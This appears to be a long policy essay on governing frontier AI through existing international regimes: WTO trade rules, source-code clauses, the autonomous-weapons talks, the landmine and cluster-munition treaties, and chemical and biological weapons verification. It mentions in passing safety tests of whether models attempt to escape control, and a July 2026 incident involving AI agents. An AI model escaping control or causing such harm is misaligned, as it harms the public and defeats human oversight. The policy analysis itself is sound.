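Stricter rules then returned through bilateral trade deals. In agreements with Jordan, Singapore, Chile, Morocco and others, the United States obtained protection beyond what TRIPS requires, such as longer patent terms and periods in which regulators may not rely on the original company's trial data to approve a generic. Each partner accepted these terms to gain access to the American market. In 2007, Congress had some similar terms softened in deals with Peru, Panama and Colombia.

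Human rights committees could do something similar for AI. If a general comment stated that governments must test dangerous models, a WTO member could cite it in defence of its testing law. But medicines campaigners wanted trade law to leave governments free to act. Frontier safety also depends on making reluctant governments act, which a Doha-style declaration would not do. A state with a large market could also get its trading partners, one at a time, to give up their freedom to act again in trade negotiations.

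### A test before release

A hypothetical Canadian law shows how the WTO agreements would apply to AI. The law bars companies from offering a model above a certain capability level in Canada until the country's AI safety institute has tested whether it helps with biological weapons or attempts to escape control. In this example, an American company sells its model both inside a household robot and as an online service.

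The robot is a product, so the TBT Agreement applies. The EU treated its draft AI Act similarly and notified it to the TBT Committee in 2021, according to slides by Locks (2023), a WTO official. Canada would have to publish its draft, let other members comment, and normally leave at least six months before the law took effect, though it could act faster in an emergency.

If only American models crossed the threshold at first, the United States might complain of discrimination. Canada would answer that the threshold was based on danger rather than origin, and it would have a good case as long as it also tested equally capable Canadian models. The SPS Agreement would not apply, so Canada would not need the formal risk assessment that the EU needed for beef and crops.

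Necessity would be harder to argue about. The United States could say that Canada should accept results from the American government's own testing centre, since the TBT Agreement encourages members to accept each other's tests where they trust the tester. It could also argue that the science is weak, and that evaluations contribute little to safety and are hard to justify if they can't tell a dangerous model from a harmless one. But as the complaining country, the United States would have to show that a milder measure would work as well, and the same scientific uncertainty makes that difficult too.

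Dangerous-capability tests have no settled international standard. The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how a company manages AI, and Canada could reasonably call it ineffective for testing dangerous capabilities. If a standards body that companies preferred later adopted a weak test, Canada would have to explain why it required a stricter one.

The online version probably falls under the services agreement, whose effect depends on what each member promised in its schedule of commitments. Canada promised in the 1990s to open its market for computer services, without frontier models in mind. A licensing rule must be objective and not needlessly burdensome, but the full test applies only if the rule undermines those promises in a way other members could not have expected. This agreement would generally constrain Canada less than the TBT Agreement would.

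A pause, by contrast, could break a promise of market access. In 2005 the Appellate Body found that an American ban on online gambling did so because it amounted to a quota of zero. It accepted that the ban could be necessary to protect public morals and order, but the United States lost because it had not shown that it applied the ban equally to domestic betting on horse races. A country that paused a class of AI models would therefore have to pause its own too. A ban on OpenAI's products alone after the July 2026 attack would have been vulnerable for the same reason, since other companies were approaching the same capabilities.

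Sekine (2024) argues in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law* that WTO rules are not suited to governing AI and make the AI Act difficult to evaluate. A carefully drafted testing law would probably still survive a WTO challenge. The larger limitation is that WTO law concerns access to markets. It does not cover how the United States regulates tests inside OpenAI's own laboratory, because those tests involve no imports.

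### Clauses on source code

If the Canadian institute also asked to read the company's source code, it would face a stricter rule in Canada's trade agreement with the United States and Mexico (USMCA). Since the 2010s, many trade agreements have barred governments from demanding source code, the instructions that programmers write, as a condition for importing, selling or using foreign software. These rules were meant to stop governments from forcing companies to hand over technology.

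*AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy* (Jones, Collins and colleagues, 2024) compares the clauses and their exceptions, which have widened over time. The CPTPP in the table is a trade agreement among twelve countries, mostly around the Pacific, which the United States helped design and then abandoned.

| Agreement | What a government may still do |
|---|---|
| CPTPP, 2018 | Require changes to the code so that it complies with the law, but with no express right to see it |
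| USMCA, 2018 | Demand code or algorithms for a specific investigation, inspection or court case |
| EU–UK, 2020 | Also impose certain requirements outside the clause, such as those under competition law |
| UK–Singapore, 2022 | Also check compliance with codes of conduct and standards |
| UK–Ukraine, 2023 | Let regulators, courts and designated assessment bodies demand code for inspections and enforcement |

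Critics of the USMCA wording, including the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives in *CUSMA 2026*, argue that it could impede AI regulation because it permits access to source code only for a "specific" inquiry. A law requiring every developer to submit its code before release would not easily fit that wording. Tech Policy Press' *Trade Pacts Should Not Have Special Secrecy Guarantees for Source Code* compares such clauses to a treaty that would stop health agencies from requiring the formula and test data of a new medicine. Brookings is more favourable, arguing that the exceptions leave governments room to pursue other legitimate aims.

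Whether the clauses obstruct an evaluation depends on what the evaluator needs. Most tests of dangerous capabilities involve giving a model tasks and watching what it does, which doesn't require source code. More thorough tests use the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Programmers don't write weights as they write source code, but the treaties don't define the term, and Jones and colleagues think a panel could reasonably read it to include algorithms, training data and even the interfaces through which outsiders use a model. Including interfaces would hinder even the simplest tests.

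The damage from these clauses is limited. They protect only foreign companies, so they don't restrict what American regulators can demand from OpenAI. Britain belongs to the CPTPP but the United States doesn't, so Britain's duties under it don't generally cover American software, unless perhaps the developer holds it through a subsidiary in a member country. Agreements also usually exempt government purchases. Both the USMCA and the CPTPP let a party take any measure it considers necessary for its essential security, while the WTO allows this only in listed situations. Canada could use this exception to justify tests on biological weapons, though less plausibly tests on discrimination. The records that mattered most in July 2026, the agents' transcripts and the internal warnings, were not source code.

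The clauses may do more harm while governments are drafting laws than in any later dispute. Jones and colleagues report that the EU narrowed its plans for the AI Act to stay consistent with its trade commitments. They also find little evidence that the clauses achieve their purpose, because the governments that force companies to disclose technology have not signed them. They would rather remove the clauses and rely on better protection of trade secrets.

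The United States withdrew its support for such clauses in October 2023, citing the need to regulate AI, and New Zealand stopped negotiating them. But the EU, Britain, Japan and others kept signing them, and Public Citizen's *Big Tech Pushes for More Giveaways in USMCA Review* says American technology companies want stronger ones.

### The WTO in 2026

Most of the WTO's work on AI takes place in committees. Before a member's product rule takes effect, other governments can question it in the TBT Committee by raising a "specific trade concern". The committee issues no ruling, but governments sometimes change a draft to avoid a dispute. At one meeting in 2023, members raised 10 new concerns and 58 old ones, according to eTrade for all's *Members discuss cybersecurity, intangible digital products, raise over 60 trade concerns*. One of the new concerns, listed in the WTO's *New Specific Trade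 Concerns* (2023), was China's about an EU proposal on the cybersecurity of digital products. In October 2025, the committee prepared for a November discussion of critical and emerging technologies, according to the WTO's *Committee reviews work on transparency, discusses AI, semiconductors, metrology in trade* (2025).

This procedure is a useful model for an AI institution because it makes governments explain their rules early and to everyone. But governments don't use it to report accidents. When the WTO held a day on AI and trade in September 2026, its director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, spoke of lower trade costs and higher productivity, according to WAM's *World Trade & Tech Day* (2026).

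The organisation also has trouble agreeing on much simpler matters. Its ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 ended without an overall declaration or agreement on its main priorities, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). Since 1998 members had repeatedly renewed a promise not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as software downloads. In its *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), the office of the US Trade Representative complained that 164 members supported extending the promise to the end of 2030 but Brazil and Turkey blocked it. The promise lapsed, and a General Council meeting in October also ended without a decision on it, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

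Sixty-seven WTO members have gone ahead with their own agreement on electronic commerce. Adding it to the WTO's rules requires a consensus, which they lack, so they have set up interim arrangements. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) describes the quarrel that followed in July. India asked what legal basis the arrangements had, Pakistan objected to the use of WTO staff, and the United States insisted that this was not a WTO agreement. A single objector could likewise keep an AI agreement among willing members out of the WTO, and the agreement would then need its own dispute procedure.

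Even the existing dispute procedure only partly works. The United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body for years, saying that the body created rights and duties that members had never agreed to, and the body has been unable to hear appeals since 2019. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, proposed filling the vacancies for the 102nd time, and the United States refused again (WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) gives both sides' reasons). A government that loses before a panel can now stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing to a body that can't hear the case. The WTO's head of legal affairs counted 25 such appeals "into the void", according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026).

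Okonjo-Iweala calls it a myth that the system has stopped functioning, and in The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) she points out that members still use committees, bilateral talks and panels. The EU, China, Brazil and others have also agreed to send appeals between themselves to arbitrators. That arrangement had 61 members and two completed appeals, according to a WTO statement published by EIN Presswire, *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. The United States has not joined, so a dispute over AI rules that it lost probably could not end in a binding decision, though one between China and the EU still could.

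### Market access as leverage

Some writers want trade agreements to set AI rules directly. Kushe and Mugdha (2025), in *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet*, consider a global AI treaty improbable, if not impossible, and bilateral deals the only workable way to harmonise rules for now. They propose duties to report AI safety incidents that may cross borders, access to audit logs for high-risk systems, and a standing committee in each agreement to update the technical details. This would save time, since governments already have negotiators, regular reviews and something to offer in return. Trade treaties have also had better measured results than most other kinds of treaty, as later sections discuss.

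So far the agreements contain little of this. Kushe and Mugdha count 18 with provisions on AI, mostly promises to cooperate or to try. Khorana and Mahate (2026), in *Rule-Makers, Rule-Takers, and Domestic Regulatory Space*, scored 16 agreements involving 50 countries on how prominent and binding their AI-relevant rules were. They found that the agreements came to cover the same topics faster than they became legally strong. They also found that most of the binding rules keep data moving across borders and stop governments from requiring local storage. A small group of countries wrote the templates, and most others adopted them. Safety testing was not among the five subjects in the study. The Southeast Asian digital economy agreement may go further. In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the ITU expects it to require common safeguards for "high-impact" models in all ten countries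 the report lists as members.

This pattern reflects the job of trade negotiators. A trade agreement usually lets a company's government challenge a foreign safety rule as too strict, but doesn't let anyone challenge it as too lax. Trade agreements can also require governments to pass laws they don't want, as TRIPS did, enforced with trade penalties. TRIPS did this because the United States, which had the largest market, wanted those laws for its own companies. With frontier AI, the country with the most leverage also hosts most of the companies that would have to comply. The EU has a large enough market to press for safety rules, but Sekine finds that it doesn't promote AI governance in its trade agreements. The United States and China have no free trade agreement with each other to which they could add an AI chapter.

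The most promising precedent is in the USMCA's labour rules. If workers at a particular factory can't organise freely, another member country can request a panel, which may ask to inspect the site, and the factory's products can lose their favourable tariffs. The same mechanism could in principle make an AI laboratory's market access depend on inspection. But the United States designed it mainly for factories in Mexico and accepted it for American ones only in narrow circumstances.

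## Autonomous weapons and the conventional weapons convention

Governments have already sent one AI problem to an existing treaty body. In November 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on the conduct of war, agreed to discuss weapons that select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to continue for two more years, without deciding whether the result would be legally binding. States that lost patience with the same body had twice before negotiated their own treaties outside it, on landmines in 1997 and on cluster munitions in 2008. These three cases are a good test of the third premise, that states can agree a new instrument in time and that the states that matter most will join it.

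Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on what it does, not what it looks like, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Once a person switches on an autonomous weapon, its sensors search for anything that matches a stored description, such as the outline of a tank. The person may not know which target it will hit, or when and where. A drone that an operator steers to its target isn't autonomous, and some autonomous weapons use no AI.

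### Five protocols and a veto

The convention sets out how states join, meet and amend the rules, while separate protocols contain the rules on weapons. The five protocols cover fragments that X-rays can't detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, lasers designed to blind, and explosives left behind after a war. A state joins by accepting at least two of them and is not bound by the rest. Adding a protocol on autonomous weapons would therefore be legally simple.

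Reaching agreement under the convention is politically difficult because its 128 parties decide by consensus. Any single country can block an agreement, and whatever passes is likely to reflect the lowest common denominator, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) notes. The rule also applies to procedure, so an objection to the agenda can keep a meeting from starting. In September 2026, Panama suggested exploring Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol, but such a conference would probably also decide by consensus.

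An advantage of the convention is that the countries with the largest armies take part. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all belong to it, and India cites their membership as its reason for keeping discussion of autonomous weapons there.

The body has acted early at least once. In 1995 it banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely, and the United States dropped its opposition even though it had been developing some. But armies lost little because they could keep their lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs, and autonomy is worth far more to them than blinding lasers were.

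### From the first meeting to the September report

Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and the 2016 review conference then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the group produced eleven guiding principles, which confirmed that international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, applies fully to these weapons, and that people stay responsible for using them because accountability can't pass to a machine. The principles aren't binding, and the group deferred the main question of how much control a person must keep.

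Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) reports that a majority tried to go further at the next review conference. Forty countries had called for new law by then. Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing negotiations. The United States proposed two years of work on a voluntary code of conduct, which attracted little support, and the conference settled on ten more days of talks in 2022.

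The group moved slowly, as the changes in its mandate show. In 2021 the parties told it to consider proposals and develop "possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked it for "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging whether the instrument would be a treaty. The experts then held 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

Procedure took up more of the time. In November 2024, Russia refused to confirm the rules for the annual meeting unless the other parties restricted observers, so the parties met informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). A year later, they shortened the format so much that the whole meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

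On 4 September 2026 the group nevertheless adopted a report by consensus. It contains an agreed description of lethal autonomous weapons, a requirement for control and human judgement to comply with the law, and measures to reduce risk. A week later several governments explained what they had given up for it, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Brazil regretted the weakening of the prohibitions and the loss of passages on reliability, predictability and traceability that had been in every earlier draft. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. The Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine reports that the American and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement that a person check targets selected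 in advance by AI.

After twelve years, the existing body had produced a list of agreed elements with no legal force. This was still more than many diplomats had expected. Germany's delegate said such substantive consensus was rare in Geneva, and the United States praised the agreed description, which the group had long been unable to settle.

### The other track in New York

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, and more than 60 of its members don't belong to the convention. The Assembly has passed resolutions on autonomous weapons since 2023 and held its own consultations in New York in 2025. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the 2024 resolution. In October 2026, 163 states supported negotiations on rules, with five against and nine abstaining, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The United States and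 Israel joined the opponents, and China abstained.

A vote of this kind can get a treaty adopted after a few states have blocked it. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus, and the General Assembly adopted the same text by vote a few days later. But the Assembly can't make states ratify a treaty. The United States signed this one but never ratified it, and Russia has not joined. China joined in 2020.

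On autonomous weapons, the New York track has so far mainly put pressure on the Geneva talks. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross had called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the experts' text, up from 42 in September 2025. Not all of them wanted to leave Geneva. South Africa, which supported negotiations, warned against moving them outside the convention, arguing that separate forums would deepen the divisions.

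### Five days in November

The review conference opened on 16 November and stalled almost at once when Russia blocked the agenda. Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate. A Russian-language working paper issued by the United Nations (2025), apparently Russia's own, had proposed that each non-state observer speak once, informally, after governments had dealt with every substantive item. The stated reason was to save scarce time. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its conduct in Ukraine. Most of the talks then took place behind closed doors, and on the last night delegates had to leave the main hall so that technicians could prepare for the opening ceremony of the world chess championship.

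Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed immediate negotiations on binding rules. The Red Cross wanted the negotiations to take one year and the United States wanted five, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. France tried to win support for a mix of binding and non-binding rules. A draft described in Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus* would have started negotiations on a "framework protocol" that mostly restated existing law.

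Even that didn't pass. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the final text, adopted on 21 November, gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and allows them to recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that a binding treaty was still possible. That is true, but the same governments would have to agree to it by consensus.

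The governments that resisted binding rules had different reasons:

- **Russia** told the September meeting that existing law already covers these weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for further limits. It also argued that autonomous weapons can reduce harm in war, and that each state should decide how people control them.
- **The United States** wanted more time to work out how existing law applies, with specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. In 2021 it had already said that it preferred a non-binding text.
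- **India** didn't want rules to stigmatise new technology or hinder legitimate research, and pointed out that states face different threats.
- **Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey** preferred a non-binding agreement, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, which retells a report in the Guardian. It puts France in this group too, although France was also promoting its hybrid.

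China's position is less clear. Antena 3 lists it among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one, but it had abstained from the vote in New York a month earlier. A French researcher quoted by The Straits Times calls its stance a "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

Accounts differ on how much the consensus rule is to blame. One diplomat told the news agency AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing negotiations. If so, a forum without a veto could have begun them with the United States at the table. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, thought that other countries were hiding behind Russia and said that "nobody's innocent". The October vote supports his view, since the United States opposed negotiations there too, even though its vote could not block them.

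### Leaving for Ottawa and Oslo

Campaigners against landmines had faced the same problem in the 1990s. The convention already had a protocol on mines, and after two years of talks the parties strengthened that protocol in May 1996. Armies had to make their mines detectable, and mines laid outside marked and fenced areas had to self-destruct. States could postpone some of these duties for nine years, and none had to give up mines altogether.

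That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa to sign a complete ban by the end of 1997. They negotiated the text in Oslo in under three weeks, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States took part and asked for a delay and for exceptions covering Korea and some mines used to protect anti-tank mines. The others refused, and the United States stayed out. In December 1997, 122 states signed.

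Norway repeated the method for cluster munitions, which scatter dozens or hundreds of small bombs, many of which do not explode until someone picks them up. When the convention's review conference of November 2006 agreed only to more expert talks, Norway invited willing states to Oslo. Those states agreed on a text 15 months after their first meeting. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch had roughly this pace in mind in 2026 when she rejected the American five-year plan, saying that states can agree on treaties in 15 months, as RBC-Ukraine reports.

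| | Landmines (Ottawa, 1997) | Cluster munitions (Oslo, 2008) |
|---|---|---|
| Result inside the convention | Restrictions without a ban, 1996 | More talks, 2006; a weaker protocol failed, 2011 |
| Time outside it | 14 months from invitation to signature | 15 months from first meeting to agreed text |
| Parties in 2026 | About 160 | About 110 |
| Main absent powers | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel | The same six |
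| Stocks that parties destroyed | More than 55 million mines | About 1.5 million munitions containing 179 million small bombs |
| Withdrawals | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland, Poland | Lithuania |

The second exit also prompted the old body to act. Within a year of Norway's announcement, the convention's parties agreed to negotiate on cluster munitions after all. By 2011 they had a draft protocol that the United States, Russia, China and India were willing to work with. It would have banned munitions made before 1980 and allowed many newer ones. About 50 states, most of them parties to the Oslo treaty, rejected it because it would have made weapons they had just outlawed seem acceptable. This time the supporters of the strong treaty used the veto. They protected their norm, but the largest owners of cluster munitions accepted no new limits. The United States said the protocol would have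 covered a large part of its stock.

Landmines turned out differently because states had already adopted the weaker protocol when campaigners left. All six absent powers in the table belong to it. The result was a strict treaty for most states and a modest one for the rest, which is untidy but better than a single text that either group would have refused. (Russia's use of mines in Ukraine shows how little the modest one can guarantee.)

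### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster munitions treaty. Lithuania, Estonia and Latvia left the landmines treaty in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, which had never accepted either ban and had used both kinds of weapon extensively in Ukraine. Their governments argued that they couldn't do without mines that their likely attacker was free to use. Finland and Poland had each destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012.

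Ukraine, also a party to the landmines treaty, began receiving American mines in late 2024 and announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and a state that is at war when it gives notice can't complete a withdrawal until the war ends. Several other parties objected to Ukraine's announcement.

The five states that left are a small share of the membership, and Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed. But the five had the most reason to fear a power outside the treaty, so their departure is better evidence of how strong the treaty is than the continued membership of states that never expected to need mines. Both treaties grew while most members thought they would lose little by doing without the weapon.

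### What stigma did to the states outside

Supporters of the two bans sought members, but they also expected a clear prohibition to make the weapon disreputable, so that even non-members would hesitate to use it. Adam Bower, a political scientist, argued in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) that the landmines treaty achieved this.

The record up to about 2020 mostly supports him. The Landmine Monitor, a yearly report by researchers connected with the campaign, found that about fifteen governments were using mines in 1999 and only two or three a decade later. Legal exports nearly stopped. The United States hasn't used antipersonnel mines since 1991, apart from a single munition in Afghanistan. But the United States stopped exporting mines in 1992, before the treaty existed, and some wars in which armies had laid mines simply ended.

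Cluster munitions are a clearer example. In 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer, announced that it would stop making them, even though the United States had not ratified the treaty banning them. It blamed falling orders and the political difficulty of getting exports approved after Saudi Arabia used Textron's weapons in Yemen. Banks and pension funds in several countries had also stopped investing in producers.

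The restraint gave way under pressure. From 2023 the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions from its old stocks, a decision President Biden called difficult. Britain and Canada said publicly that they didn't support the use of these weapons. Stigma made the American government explain its decision but didn't stop the shipments. American policy on landmines has also changed with the presidency. Obama restricted their use in 2014, Trump relaxed the restrictions in 2020 and Biden restored them in 2022.

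Autonomous weapons would be harder to stigmatise than mines, even under a strict treaty. A mine and the injuries it causes are visible, while an autonomous drone may look the same as one that a person controls, and a software update may turn one into the other. Anews notes that public information doesn't always show how much a person was involved in a particular attack. But India's objection suggests that at least one government takes the prospect of stigma seriously.

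### Frontier AI and the choice of who must agree

Both models are less suitable for frontier AI because few states have leading developers. The landmines treaty could achieve a good deal without the United States and China because its own members had tens of millions of mines to destroy. A frontier AI treaty without those two countries would have very little to limit. France has Mistral, and Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American parent company. In September 2026, Singapore's delegate similarly said that a binding treaty on autonomous weapons would hardly be effective if the states with significant capabilities stayed outside it.

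The convention's consensus rule gives each of its 128 parties a veto. If a frontier AI body used the same rule, nearly all of those parties would be deciding about companies in another country. Russia, which did the most to stop the talks in November, hosts no leading AI developer. A country in that position could block an agreement that the United States and China had both accepted.

Stigma might work better against particular AI practices than against the technology itself. Governments and companies value frontier models more than most generals ever valued landmines, so a campaign to stigmatize the models would face much stronger resistance. But few people since July 2026 would defend a practice such as testing cyberattack abilities on a network with a route to the internet. AI companies also have customers, investors and staff in many countries, so outside disapproval could put more pressure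 on them than it put on the Russian army. That would still depend on somebody finding out about the practice, and nobody outside OpenAI knew of its early warnings.

The experience of the Baltic states and Finland shows the risk of accepting limits before a rival does. A government that limits its own AI developers while a rival continues is in much the same position as Finland was after destroying its mines, and would probably leave the treaty when the rivalry became serious. A treaty would therefore have to bind both the United States and China, the two states that matter most, from the start. According to Antena 3, American officials said at the November conference that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that same week, although the United States still hesitated to accept a binding treaty.

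Negotiators could write this condition into a treaty by delaying its entry into force until both countries have ratified. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has such a clause, which names 44 states. Thirty years later it isn't in force, and the United States and China are among the states that have signed but not ratified. A clause that named only two states would be easier to satisfy, but either could still keep the treaty from taking effect for everyone else.

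## Chemical and biological weapons: a treaty with inspectors and one without

The United States, China and Russia have all joined two treaties that each ban a whole class of weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The chemical treaty has an organisation in The Hague that sends inspectors into factories and military depots, while the biological treaty has a four-person office in Geneva with no power to inspect. According to the first premise of the argument for an AI treaty, controlling the risks requires verification, among other things. If the biological ban had worked about as well as the chemical one, states could perhaps leave inspectors, the hardest part to agree on, out of an AI treaty.

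### Four people in Geneva

States promised in 1925 not to use chemical or biological weapons in war, but many kept stocks. In the late 1960s, talks on a full ban stalled over how to inspect chemical plants, so Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately. President Nixon gave up the American biological programme in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military use for it, and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to treat the two kinds of weapon separately.

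The resulting convention forbids its parties to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons, or to help anyone else do so. Parties must also destroy any they have and prevent such work on their territory. The ban depends on purpose, so a laboratory may keep anthrax to make a vaccine, but only in amounts that the work justifies.

A party to the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of violating it can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto. Russia made the only such complaint, in 2022, about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and only China voted with it.

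The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) says that no international organisation implements the treaty. The unit, which dates from 2006, prepares meetings, runs a database of offers of help and collects reports. A conference in 2022 raised its staff from three to four.

The reports are the closest thing the convention has to verification, but nobody checks them. Since 1987, parties have been supposed to submit one every year covering their high-security laboratories, defence research, unusual disease outbreaks, vaccine plants and past weapons programmes. The most submitted in a single year is 113, from about 60 per cent of the 189 parties. By September 2025, 108 had arrived. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence building measures*, call the reports a promising tool but list low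 participation, doubts about accuracy, little analysis and restricted access to many of them. An official from the unit told delegates that the forms had not changed since 2011, according to a United Nations transcript.

### What the Soviet Union hid

The Soviet Union helped write the convention and was one of the three governments that kept the official text. Soon after signing, it set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that worked on weapons and employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible for years. The United States suspected a violation but had no right to visit the site, and the Soviet Union could have vetoed a Security Council inquiry.

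The defector Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of the institutes, told British intelligence about the secret programme in 1989. British and American experts visited four sites in January 1991 and left convinced that the work was for weapons, although their hosts denied it. President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

The visitors recognised what they saw, but without Pasechnik they would hardly have known where to look. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq, who had far stronger powers than any treaty gives, noticed that the country had imported much more growth medium for bacteria than its hospitals could use. In 1995 Iraq admitted making biological weapons. So inspection can work in biology, but it may need more access than states will accept unless they have lost a war.

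Negotiators started work on a verification protocol in 1995. Their drafts would have made states declare the most relevant laboratories and plants, allowed both random visits and visits prompted by suspicion, and created an organisation to carry them out. In July 2001, the United States rejected the chair's compromise text. It argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat and would expose American defence research and companies' trade secrets. CBW Events, which publishes daily accounts of the convention's meetings, believes the work could have continued without the consensus rule, which also stalled the talks on autonomous weapons. Several delegates wanted to continue, but without the United States, the inspections would have missed the largest biotechnology industry in the world.

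In 2022 the parties set up a new working group on seven subjects, including verification, and urged it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, but it did not. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that at the annual meeting in December 2025, the parties could not agree on a programme of work or even on rules of procedure. About a dozen delegations spoke, and none explicitly supported Russia's position, according to CBW Events. The meeting was scheduled for three days but closed on the first evening, after governments had submitted their statements in writing.

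The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes some progress in August 2026 on creating a body to track new science. Governments still disagreed about exports, with some wanting easier access to biological materials and others insisting on their right to refuse it. The negotiating group has five days left, in December 2026, to finish its report for a review conference in 2027. The report can only recommend measures, so inspections would need a further agreement.

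### Inspectors in The Hague

The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997 and now has 193 parties. It also bans weapons by purpose, so any toxic chemical counts if someone means to use it as a weapon. For the inspectors, it adds three lists, called schedules:

- **Schedule 1** covers chemicals with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard gas. A state may hold at most one tonne in total, for purposes such as research and testing protective equipment.
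- **Schedule 2** covers chemicals with some commercial use, such as thiodiglycol, which goes into inks and can be turned into mustard gas.
- **Schedule 3** covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War gas that is now an ingredient of plastics.

Each state declares its weapons, its former weapons factories and the civilian plants that handle listed chemicals above certain amounts. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) compares these declarations with what its inspectors find. The inspectors watch the destruction of weapons and visit a selection of civilian plants every year. They can send samples to laboratories in several countries, which must keep passing the OPCW's proficiency tests to stay on its list, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025).

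The OPCW has about 500 staff. In November 2025 its members approved a budget of €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification. OPCW (2025) also notes that 32 states were behind with their payments. To save money, members cut the year's civilian plant inspections to 210. In *Administrative and Financial Matters*, the Indian delegation to the OPCW objected that the same budget could have paid for the usual 241.

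A party can also demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another party's territory. The other state can't refuse, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The inspected state may cover equipment or switch off computers that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. No party has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that did would risk revealing its intelligence sources, finding nothing and facing a similar demand in return.

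Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons. The United States destroyed the last of them in Kentucky in July 2023, eleven years after the final treaty deadline, and the OPCW verified the destruction. No international body verified the destruction of the Soviet biological weapons.

But the OPCW could verify only what states had declared. It confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared stock. Less than six months later, someone used Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, against a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blames Russia, which denies responsibility. The British foreign ministry's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* also accuses Russia of systematically using toxic chemicals in Ukraine, and asks states to update the verification system in time for a review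 in 2028.

### Syria, 2013 to 2026

In August 2013 a sarin attack on Eastern Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people. Syria joined the convention within weeks to avert Western military strikes. The National's *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia had pressed it to join. An international operation removed about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals during a civil war, and most were gone by August 2014.

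The Assad government had kept some of its programme, and its air force later used both sarin and chlorine. Many industries need chlorine, so it is on none of the schedules and inspectors had not been counting it. Syria had declared 26 sites, but the OPCW had reason to believe there were about 100 more, according to the Associated Press's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

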